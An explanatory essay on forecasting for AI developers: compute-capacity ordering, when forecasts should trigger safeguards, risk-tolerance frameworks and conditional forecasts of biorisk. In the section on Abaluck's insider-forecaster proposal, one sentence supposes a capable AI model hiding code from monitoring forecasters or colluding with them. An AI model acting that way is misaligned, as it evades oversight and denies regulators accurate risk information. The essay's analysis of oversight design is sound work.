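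Among those other costs, partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate, Anthropic would need about $62 billion a year in revenue, still excluding salaries. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore just about survive several years without growth, but it would use up its reserves and still owe about $449 billion for the years after 2030.

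Some of the reserves also come from companies whose finances are tied to Anthropic's. Broadcom, AMD, Alphabet and Microsoft took part in the private placement, and all four supply Anthropic with compute or equipment. If demand for AI fell, they would be less able to invest again.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected a revenue run rate above $20 billion by the end of that year. The commitments were thus about 70 times the expected run rate, compared with 11 times for Anthropic a year later. This comparison is unfair to OpenAI, since a fast-growing company's ratio can fall a long way in a year. Partners can also take on part of the cost. CNA describes OpenAI's Stargate project as a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI is expected to share with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX.

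OpenAI had less income to fall back on. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025. OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so outsiders can't separate its firm commitments from its conditional ones, as they can for Anthropic. They therefore can't work out how far its revenue could fall before it failed to pay.

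Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Both companies have profitable businesses outside AI that would help cover the cost if they ordered too much capacity.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer must order next year's capacity before it knows demand. Each unit costs 1 and earns 3 if sold to customers, as in Amodei's illustration. There is a 20% chance that demand will be 50 units, a 40% chance of 100, a 30% chance of 200 and a 10% chance of 400, which gives an average of 150. The table shows the profit from each order.

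| Units ordered | Demand 50 | Demand 100 | Demand 200 | Demand 400 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 170 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| 200 | −50 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 190 |
| 400 | −250 | −100 | 200 | 800 | 50 |

Ordering 200 units gives the highest expected profit. The newspaper seller's rule gives the same answer, because a unit is worth ordering only if the developer has more than a one-in-three chance of selling it, and the next 200 units have a 10% chance of being sold.

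Ordering 200 units also loses 50 if demand is only 50 units, which would bankrupt a developer that has no reserves to absorb the loss. If such a developer ordered 200 units every year, and demand in each year were independent of the other years, it would have a 67% chance of going bankrupt within five years. To be sure of paying its bills, it can order at most 150 units, because its revenue would be 150 in the worst case. The smaller order lowers its expected profit from 190 to 180.

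The limit depends on the lowest possible demand, however unlikely. If that were 30 instead of 50, the developer without reserves could order only 90 units, for an expected profit of 144. If demand could fall to zero, the developer couldn't safely order anything. In practice, such a developer has to accept some chance of ruin, and its forecasters should spend much of their time estimating the low end of the demand distribution.

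Each unit of reserves lets the developer order one more unit of capacity. In the example, reserves of 50 raise the expected profit by 10 a year. This is one reason for Anthropic to hold cash, although a developer would have to weigh the gain against the cost of raising the money.

A real developer would have trouble deciding how much a unit of capacity earns. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, but only about $1.80 for each dollar it spent on all compute, including research. Under the quantile rule, the first figure would justify covering demand up to the 85th percentile, and the second only up to the 45th. The 85th is too high because customers wouldn't buy the models without the research behind them, and the 45th is too low because it assumes today's sales must cover all the research costs of future models.

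The example also treats unsold capacity as worthless, but a developer can give it to its researchers. Ordering 400 units would be better than ordering 200 if each unsold unit were worth at least 0.78 to the researchers. Amodei expects diminishing returns to research compute, so that much extra capacity seems unlikely to be worth so much per unit. Even if it were, the research wouldn't bring in money to pay the supplier this year, so it wouldn't protect a developer without reserves.

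### What cancellable capacity is worth

Suppose the supplier also offers capacity that the developer can cancel for nothing once it knows demand. A firm unit costs 1 whether or not the developer needs it. A cancellable unit has a higher price, but the developer pays only if it keeps the unit. If the chance of needing a unit is u and the cancellable price is p, the cancellable unit is cheaper on average when

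> u × p < 1, or p < 1/u

A 50% premium is therefore well worth paying for capacity that the developer probably won't use, but not for capacity that it will almost certainly use.

| Units | Chance of needing them | Expected profit per firm unit | Highest price worth paying for a cancellable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 51–100 | 80% | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 101–200 | 40% | 0.2 | 2.50 |
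| 201–400 | 10% | −0.7 | 3.00 |

The highest price worth paying for each of the last 200 units is 3, because no unit earns more than that. If cancellable units cost 1.5, the developer should order 100 firm units and 300 cancellable ones. This raises its expected profit from 190 to 260 and leaves a profit of 50 even in the worst case, so a developer without reserves can place the same order. A perfect forecast of demand would raise expected profit from 190 to 300, and cancellable capacity at a 50% premium provides 70 of that gain of 110.

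Notice periods reduce this value. Suppose the developer must keep paying for three months after cancelling, without being able to use the capacity. The highest price worth paying for units 101 to 200 then falls from 2.50 to about 1.82. Anthropic can leave its two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the notice period would cost roughly $9 billion. Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on this compute if it doesn't cancel, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

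SpaceX can also end the agreements on 90 days' notice. A supplier is most likely to withdraw when compute is scarce and another customer will pay more, which is also when the developer most needs the capacity. If the supplier in the example withdrew in half the cases where the developer needed units 101 to 200, the highest price worth paying without a notice period would fall from 2.50 to 2.00.

A developer can also wait and buy capacity at short notice. Anthropic did this in the third quarter, when it spent about half of its $9.9 billion compute budget on this more expensive capacity. Its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss partly to $2 billion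 of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the extra compute, it would have had to turn away customers or cut research. In the example, a developer that runs short should pay any price below 3.

A developer that waits may find that nobody has capacity to sell. Anthropic partly avoids this risk by securing data-centre space early and ordering the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. Suppose the space makes up 0.2 of the cost of a unit and the chips 0.8. If a developer reserves space for units 201 to 400 and buys the chips only if demand reaches 400, those units cost an average of 0.28 each and earn 0.30. Ordering the same units outright would lose an average of 0.7 each. Reserving space first works only if the chips can arrive in time.

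### What a scored forecast would have added

A plan for tenfold growth combines a forecast with a choice about risk. A cautious company that expected 20-fold growth could place the same order as a bold one that expected fivefold growth. In the example, two developers with identical forecasts order 200 and 150 units because only one has reserves. Outsiders therefore can't tell from Anthropic's orders what growth it expected or whether its forecasters did well.

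Amodei's public remarks don't make clear how much growth Anthropic planned for. In February he said the company's compute wouldn't cover tenfold growth, but in May he said it had planned for up to tenfold growth. He may have been talking about different years, since much of the February discussion concerned 2027. A dated forecast with a probability for each range of growth would have made the plan clear.

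It would also have helped with the decision. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that growth will exceed tenfold and another gives 35%. Both might accept tenfold growth as the basis for firm orders. But at the costs above, reserving extra data-centre space is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above about 9%, so only the second forecaster would recommend it. If growth did exceed tenfold, the first forecaster's logarithmic penalty would be 3.00 and the second's 1.05.

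A forecast can be scored without covering every detail of the business. One bettor quoted by thezvi had wagered that Anthropic's run rate wouldn't grow tenfold in 2026, and later put his chance of winning at about 30%. Anyone with the year-end figure can score that estimate.

Demand forecasts are harder to score when capacity runs out. If a developer has 200 units and sells them all, it knows that demand was at least 200 but can't tell whether it was 200 or 400. It can still score the forecast probability of selling out. To score the rest of the distribution, it needs records of the customers it turned away and the usage limits it imposed, and rules, agreed beforehand, for estimating demand from them.

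Publishing the full distribution could be expensive, because suppliers that saw a high chance of a shortage could raise their prices. The developer could instead give a dated copy to its board or an outside auditor and publish it after signing the contracts. Anthropic's forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028 is public, but it can't be scored as a full distribution can, because the range has no stated probability.

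One surprising year isn't enough to judge a forecaster. Suppose she gave demand of 400 a 10% chance and it happened. Her manager had been 80% confident in her figure, and thought that if she was wrong, the true chance was 40%. After the surprise, he should consider the two figures equally likely to be right, which gives a 25% chance of such high demand in a similar year. He wouldn't necessarily learn much more from four quarters of unexpectedly high demand, because one popular product might have caused them all.

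If the chance of needing the next 200 units is 25%, the manager should still order only the first 200, because the next 200 are worth buying only if that chance is above one in three. If he concluded from the one surprise that the chance was 40%, he would order 400 and lose 250 if demand fell to 50.

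## When should a forecast trigger safety measures?

Developers have to start work on safeguards, as they do on data centres, before they know when they will need them. But most safety frameworks rely on tests rather than forecasts, and require stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces this approach to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined capability levels and the protections each would require.

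A test gives evidence about a real model, but that evidence may come too late. Suppose a developer finishes training a model, finds that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and needs six months to build the safeguards. It must either delay the release by six months or release the model without adequate protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most of the 12 companies it assessed had no clear, binding commitment to stop if their safeguards proved insufficient. A developer without such a commitment may release the model anyway and put the public at risk, rather than lose six months of revenue.

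Protection against theft can't wait for a test, because thieves can copy a model's files as soon as they exist. For other safeguards, testing during development helps, and the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute. But a test halfway through a four-month training run gives only two months' warning, so a developer whose safeguards take six months to put in place still needs a forecast.

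### How early to start

The developer needs to know how long the safeguard will take to build, which is the lead time, and what chance of being late it can tolerate. This tolerance is an action threshold, so it should be low if starting early is cheap and being late could be disastrous. Work should start no later than the point at which

> P(capability arrives within the lead time) = tolerated chance of being late

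If the lead time is six months and the tolerated chance is 5%, the answer depends on the shape of the forecast. The simplest forecast has a constant hazard, which means that a capability that hasn't arrived yet is equally likely to arrive in any coming month. If h is the monthly rate,

> 1 − e^(−6h) = 0.05, so h ≈ 0.00855
>
> median arrival = ln 2 / h ≈ 81 months

The developer should therefore start work on the safeguard while the median arrival date is still almost seven years away. The start is this early because a constant hazard puts a lot of probability on early dates. In late 2026, a manager who is told only that the median is 2033 can't tell that this work should already have begun.

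A narrower forecast allows a later start. If a forecaster sees only a 5% chance that the capability will arrive in less than half the median time, the developer can wait to start until the median is 12 months away. The table shows, for a 5% tolerance, how many months away the median should be when work starts.

| Forecast | Lead time 6 months | Lead time 12 months | Lead time 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
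| Constant hazard | 81 | 162 | 243 |
| 5% chance of arrival in under a quarter of the median time | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| 5% chance of arrival in under half the median time | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The developer's tolerance for being late matters just as much. With a constant hazard and a six-month lead time, a developer that tolerates a 20% chance of being late can start building the safeguard when the forecast's median date is 19 months away. One that tolerates only a 1% chance should start when the median is 34 years away, which in practice means starting now.

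A constant hazard suits a developer that knows almost nothing about timing. If test scores have been rising steadily towards a threshold, the developer can justify a narrower forecast. But AI has often surprised forecasters, and an overconfident forecast can lead the developer to start too late. Suppose it uses the last row of the table and starts when the median is 12 months away, but the second row describes the real uncertainty. Its chance of being late is then about 20% instead of 5%, if the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. Project delays can raise the risk even more. If the safeguard takes 12 months instead of six, the developer with the narrow forecast has a 50% chance of being late, compared with about 10% for one that started under a constant hazard.

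The rule can also fail completely. If the hazard is constant and the median is 162 months away, the chance of arrival within six months is about 2.5%, which is below the tolerance. That chance stays the same for as long as the capability hasn't arrived, so a developer that repeats the calculation every month will never start. The chance that the capability arrives within ten years, with no work done, is 40%. To avoid this, the developer can use today's forecast to set a start date. That forecast gives a 5% chance of arrival within 12 months, so work should start in six months. The developer should postpone it only if new evidence makes the capability look less likely, not merely because the capability hasn't arrived yet.

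### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Before it was certain, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

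The precaution came 25 days before the announcement. That was early enough to restrict who worked with the model, but work on a safeguard that takes six months to prepare would have had to start by the beginning of March for it to be ready by September. OpenAI was also judging an existing model, which is easier than forecasting what a future one will do.

"Cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 60%. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any powerful model, because testers can never try everything. OpenAI was right about Astra, but one case isn't enough to judge whether the phrase is a good trigger. If a company used it to trigger precautions for ten models and only one proved dangerous, the precautions for the other nine might still have been worthwhile, provided they imposed little burden.

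### What the companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. None of the companies used a combination of probability and severity to state how much risk it would accept.

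OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Two companies using this definition could accept annual risks as different as 1% and one in a million. Google DeepMind's framework used the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and set no explicit limit for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic wanted its safeguards to make it "highly unlikely" that people could consistently extract dangerous help, but it didn't give a number either.

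OpenAI put numbers on one capability threshold, for AI that speeds up its own development. A model would cross it by producing an improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. This is much easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful uplift". But a model would cross the threshold only after the faster progress had happened, so a developer that needs a year to prepare would still have to forecast the crossing date.

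These scores need some caution because the criteria follow a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment, and because companies may do more or less in practice than they promise in writing. But anyone can check whether a company's framework states a probability. Companies also have a legal reason to leave it out. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a company that states no limit can't be fined for exceeding it.

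The wording dates from 2025, when the current frameworks were OpenAI's April version and Google DeepMind's September version, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, including their external review. GovAI cautiously supports the new approach because it would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make promises they won't keep.

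Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals, and the company reports whether it has met them. In April 2026, it reported that it had started two ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can use these updates to check whether the work is on schedule, but they need a capability forecast to judge whether the schedule is early enough. A safeguard due in a year may be soon enough if the chance of needing it earlier is 2%, but not if the chance is 40%.

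### What the EU Code asks developers to forecast

The EU Code comes closer to requiring a forecast-based trigger. Companies can choose to follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, or show that they comply by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

Under the Code, a developer divides each serious risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what its models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and explains its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies.

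A developer can apply the lead-time rule to a distribution such as "5% by June 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2031", but not to a range such as "between 2027 and 2030", which doesn't give the probability of an arrival in the next six months. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, published a sample framework for developers to adapt, which includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

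These estimates affect what developers must do under other parts of the Code. Developers must act if a risk is unacceptable or if they can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements to a model after testing, capabilities that tests miss, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Estimating that accuracy properly requires keeping and scoring old forecasts.

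The EU's AI Office could do some of this scoring. Developers that sign the Code must give the office access to their full frameworks within five business days of confirming them, so it will see the timelines even if the public doesn't. But the chairs who led the drafting of this part of the Code complained that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier AI developments, and recommended a technical foresight unit. The Code also allows developers to be vague, for example by describing a probability as "unlikely" and a risk as "moderate".

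At one meeting, the taskforce of companies that signed the Code also considered combining their forecasts into a view of the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the next meeting, on 17 July, the taskforce discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessment.

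A government that wants to be ready for the first dangerous model needs to know the probability that at least one company will build it, not the average of the companies' forecasts. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of building one within six months, the chance that at least one of them will is 23%. The government may therefore have to start preparing well before any single company would. The true figure is probably lower than 23%, because the companies use similar methods and tend to make progress at the same time.

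### Calculating a risk step by step

A developer could set a tolerance such as "at most a 2% chance a year of an attack that costs $2 billion", but it would then have to estimate that chance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that safety standards in other industries already define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but that few people have applied these methods to the most advanced AI. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a model from insurance in which the total loss over a year is

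> total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of harmful events that year, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of the losses doesn't depend on the number of events, the expected loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event.

Analysts first choose a scenario, such as criminals using an AI model to break into companies' networks and demand a ransom. They then estimate how often it would happen. If 20 groups try this each year, 10% of them get past the developer's filters, and 5% of those carry out an attack they couldn't have managed without the model, the expected rate is 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years.

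To account for severity, suppose nine in ten attacks cost $50 million and the tenth costs $2 billion. The average is $245 million per attack, so the expected loss is $24.5 million a year. But the losses are very uneven. About nine years in ten have no attack, and the roughly 1% annual chance of a $2 billion attack accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected loss.

The last step is to work out how uncertain the result is. Perhaps the analysts are 90% sure that each of their three frequency estimates is right to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined frequency is right to within a factor of about 6.7, again with 90% confidence. The chance of a $2 billion attack could therefore be from 0.15% to 6.5% a year. The developer's limit of 2% lies within this range, so the analysts can't tell from this calculation whether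 the risk is acceptable.

The forecast can still show what to find out next. If the developer tested its filters thoroughly enough to know exactly how many groups get past them, the range would narrow to between 0.2% and 4.6%. Severity may need even more attention, because the expected loss would be more than eight times as high if the worst attacks cost $20 billion rather than $2 billion. There may also be no past attacks of that size to learn from.

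A developer can also apply the calculation to future models to decide when to start work on safeguards. The best estimate for the current model is 1%, which is below the limit. Suppose forecasters see a 30% chance that a model arriving within six months will triple the criminals' success rate and raise the risk to 3%. If the safeguards take six months to build and the developer tolerates only a 5% chance of being late, it should start work now.

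### Dangers that nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. Almost all the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% for finding new kinds of danger, and none scored above 10%. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to find more scenarios. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They aim to imagine as many of the last group as possible before any of them happens.

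One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely the catastrophe is in a given period and how much it would cost. An agency adds the estimates to its running total, publishes them with the story, and commissions another story. An American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has happened. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI model's help and releases it on the New York subway.

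The paper also estimates what analysts miss if they rely only on past events. They may think of some of the imagined dangers anyway. If they would notice a fraction π of that risk, they underestimate the expected loss by

> (1 − π) × frequency × average loss

If ten separate scenarios each have a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year and would each cause a $4 billion loss, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Without stories describing these scenarios, analysts who notice only 30% of the risk would underestimate the expected loss by $140 million a year.

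This result depends on the underwriters getting the probabilities and losses right on average, and there may be no events to check their estimates against. If they overestimated each probability threefold, they would put the expected loss at $600 million, an error of $400 million, which is nearly three times the error of the analysts who wrote no stories. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a reality check and discuss what happens when anxious underwriters exaggerate a danger. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, and examining several kinds of risk at once.

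Adding detail to a story can make it more vivid, but it also makes that exact sequence of events less likely. A story with five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, has only about a 3% chance of happening as written. Stories can also overlap, so an agency that adds up the probabilities of 20 versions of a subway attack will count the same risk many times. A long list of stories might also make people overconfident that little is missing from it.

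The stories may be useful even if the probabilities are poor. A team that writes about an unfamiliar kind of attack has to describe what the AI model contributes to it. The developer can then test for that capability, estimate when it might arrive, and work out how long a defence would take to build. Writing these stories takes less effort than building most safeguards, so a developer can reasonably do it before anyone agrees on the probabilities.

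### Forecasts from inside the laboratories

A developer that forecasts its own dangers has an incentive to predict that they will arrive later, because early safeguards cost money. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or other outside body run AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer continued as planned. A probability above a set level would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in developing advanced models while people carried out an audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

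The questions would be as precise as those on a prediction market. In one of Abaluck's examples, forecasters assume that OpenAI gives the public access to a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse. They estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

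Unlike testing alone, the proposal lets the regulator act before a model has shown a dangerous capability and lets developers know in advance what would end a pause. The forecasters could also notice things that public forecasters can't, such as an unexpected jump in the performance of a model still in training.

But a threshold for a very large disaster would probably be too low for anyone to check the forecasts properly. Suppose a pause costs $20 billion and would prevent a disaster that kills a million people. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, it should order the pause at any probability above 0.2%. The chance of no disaster in ten years would be 98% if the true risk were 0.2% a year and 90% if it were 1%, so a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence about which figure was right. Abaluck does not set a threshold, although he argues that a risk of extinction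 above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

Abaluck would test the AI forecasters on more frequent events, including model release dates, the scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. These tests would reveal incompetent forecasters, but a good record on release dates might not carry over to epidemics. He would also want proof that the AI forecasters could match human forecasters before regulators relied on them. In June 2026, he judged the best AI models to be about as accurate as the median member of the public and still worse than superforecasters. The claim of parity on ForecastBench came a month later, but it concerned general questions and public information.

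A successful trigger would also prevent people from scoring the forecasts that mattered most. If forecasters gave a high probability of disaster and the regulator stopped the release, nobody would learn whether the disaster would have happened, so a false alarm might look the same as a disaster averted. People could only score the forecasts that were too low to trigger action.

False alarms could be common. Suppose the true risk is below the threshold, but errors push a forecaster's monthly estimate above it one month in six. If the errors are independent from month to month, there is an 89% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Using the median estimate of five independent forecasters lowers this to 35%, though the benefit would be smaller if their errors were correlated. One of Abaluck's options for combining different dangers is to use the highest probability among them. This would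 produce more false alarms because any one estimate could trigger the safety measures.

Developers might also manipulate the forecasts by keeping sensitive work out of the files that the forecasters read, or by writing research notes that play down a danger. Abaluck proposes audits and severe penalties for deliberate concealment, including criminal liability. A capable AI model might also hide code from the forecasters or collude with them. Abaluck would therefore use several forecasters of different origins and keep developers from knowing which ones, but he doubts that anyone can prevent concealment entirely.

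The access creates another risk because a forecaster built on one company's model would read its rivals' secrets. Abaluck would run the forecasters on secure machines with no outside connection and let them release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

The forecasters would also miss dangers that nobody had asked about. Some questions could describe only the outcome, such as whether any AI-related incident will kill a million people. These would cover causes missing from the list, but the forecasters would have even less evidence for their estimates.

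The objections are more serious for a pause than for an early start on safeguards. A developer that begins a $2 million safeguard six months too soon because of a false alarm loses little, while an unnecessary halt to the whole industry could cost billions. A regulator could let one high forecast trigger an audit, but require several high forecasts or the agreement of human forecasters before ordering a pause. If the predicted disaster could happen before that confirmation came, the regulator would have to act without it.

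## Can forecasts show which action would reduce a risk?

When a forecast crosses an action threshold, the developer has to choose a response, such as delaying the model, filtering its answers or limiting who can use it. An ordinary forecast doesn't help with this choice, because it includes the forecasters' guess about what the developer will do.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if another event or action occurs. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a misuse incident that causes a $40 million loss at 8% if the developer does nothing, 5% if it adds a filter and 1% if it delays the release. If the actions cause these differences, the filter prevents an expected loss of $1.2 million and the delay prevents $2.8 million, and the developer can compare each figure with the cost of the action. The condition can also be an event that the developer doesn't control, such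 as a model passing a test. People can then use the forecast to judge how worried to be if that event happens.

### The panel on biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports conditional forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The table shows the median expert's answers.

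| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. If the two measures caused the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average. However, 0.4% is the forecast with both measures in place, so a developer can't tell from it what its own protections would achieve if governments didn't require screening.

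Most participants had expected AI to reach the first capability, matching the virologists, only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the institute and the non-profit SecureBio found OpenAI's o3 model could match them by April 2025. A forecaster who had given the median answers should then have raised her estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

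A later survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives a rough check on whether people did this. After o3's result, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median probability of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The panel was different and the definition of an outbreak slightly wider, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that what people say they would believe after an event may be a poor guide to what they believe once it has happened.

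The second panel also forecast the results of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
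|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. There were about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the models could still have helped a little, but the result is hard to reconcile with an improvement as large as the forecasters expected. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

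Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute also asked what their estimates would be after a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the people using models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did.

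A developer could use these answers to decide beforehand which trial result would trigger stronger safeguards. For this purpose, the developer only wants to know how much danger the result indicates, so it doesn't matter that a trial can't cause an outbreak. The developer needs a different kind of forecast to find out whether the safeguards would work.

The outbreak forecasts themselves will be very hard to check, because a single year without an epidemic would hardly favour 0.3% over 1.5%.

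### Policies for 2030

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, applied conditional forecasts to government policy in a two-day workshop in 2023. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed and ranked developments that could lead to each scenario. The organisers then worked with the experts to identify policies that might affect the twenty or so most important developments, and wrote forecasting questions about them.

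Forecasters estimated the probability that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without policies on AI hardware. An organisation counted as being at the forefront if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used for the first transformative AI system. The median forecasts were 51% and 68%, and the lower figure is presumably the one with the policies in place.

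About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard deviation of the median of five would be about 11 points, so another five people could easily have given quite different numbers. The 17-point gap may be more reliable than either number if the same people answered both versions, because anyone who generally forecasts too high would do so in both, and those errors would partly cancel. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

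### When delays seem to cause incidents

More forecasters would reduce the noise, but even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast can point to the wrong action. Suppose half of a developer's new models are dangerous. The developer has some idea which ones they are, so it delays 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones to work on safeguards. Delaying a model halves its risk of an incident, from 20% to 10% for dangerous models and from 2% to 1% for safe ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 models.

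| | Dangerous models | Incidents | Safe models | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 400 | 40 | 100 | 1 | 8.2% |
| Released at once | 100 | 20 | 400 | 8 | 5.6% |

Delay halves the risk of an incident for every model. Incidents still follow 8.2% of delays and only 5.6% of immediate releases, because the developer mostly delays dangerous models. Comparing these two rates therefore makes delay seem to increase the risk.

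A causal forecast gives the probability of an incident if the developer deliberately chose to delay, whatever kind of model it had. Half the models are dangerous, so the figures are

> Delay every model: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%
>
> Release every model at once: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

In general, if Y is the outcome, X the action and z the type of model, the two kinds of forecast are

> Conditional: P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)
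>
> Causal: P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

The conditional forecast weights each type by its share of the models that received the action, while the causal forecast uses its share of all models. Here z covers everything that affects both the developer's choice and the risk.

Scoring the forecasts won't reveal the problem. A forecaster who can't tell the types of model apart will get the best possible average score by forecasting 8.2% for delayed models and 5.6% for the others, and a worse one by giving the causal figures of 5.5% and 11%. If managers followed the better-scoring forecasts and stopped delaying models, the overall incident rate would rise from 6.9% to 11%.

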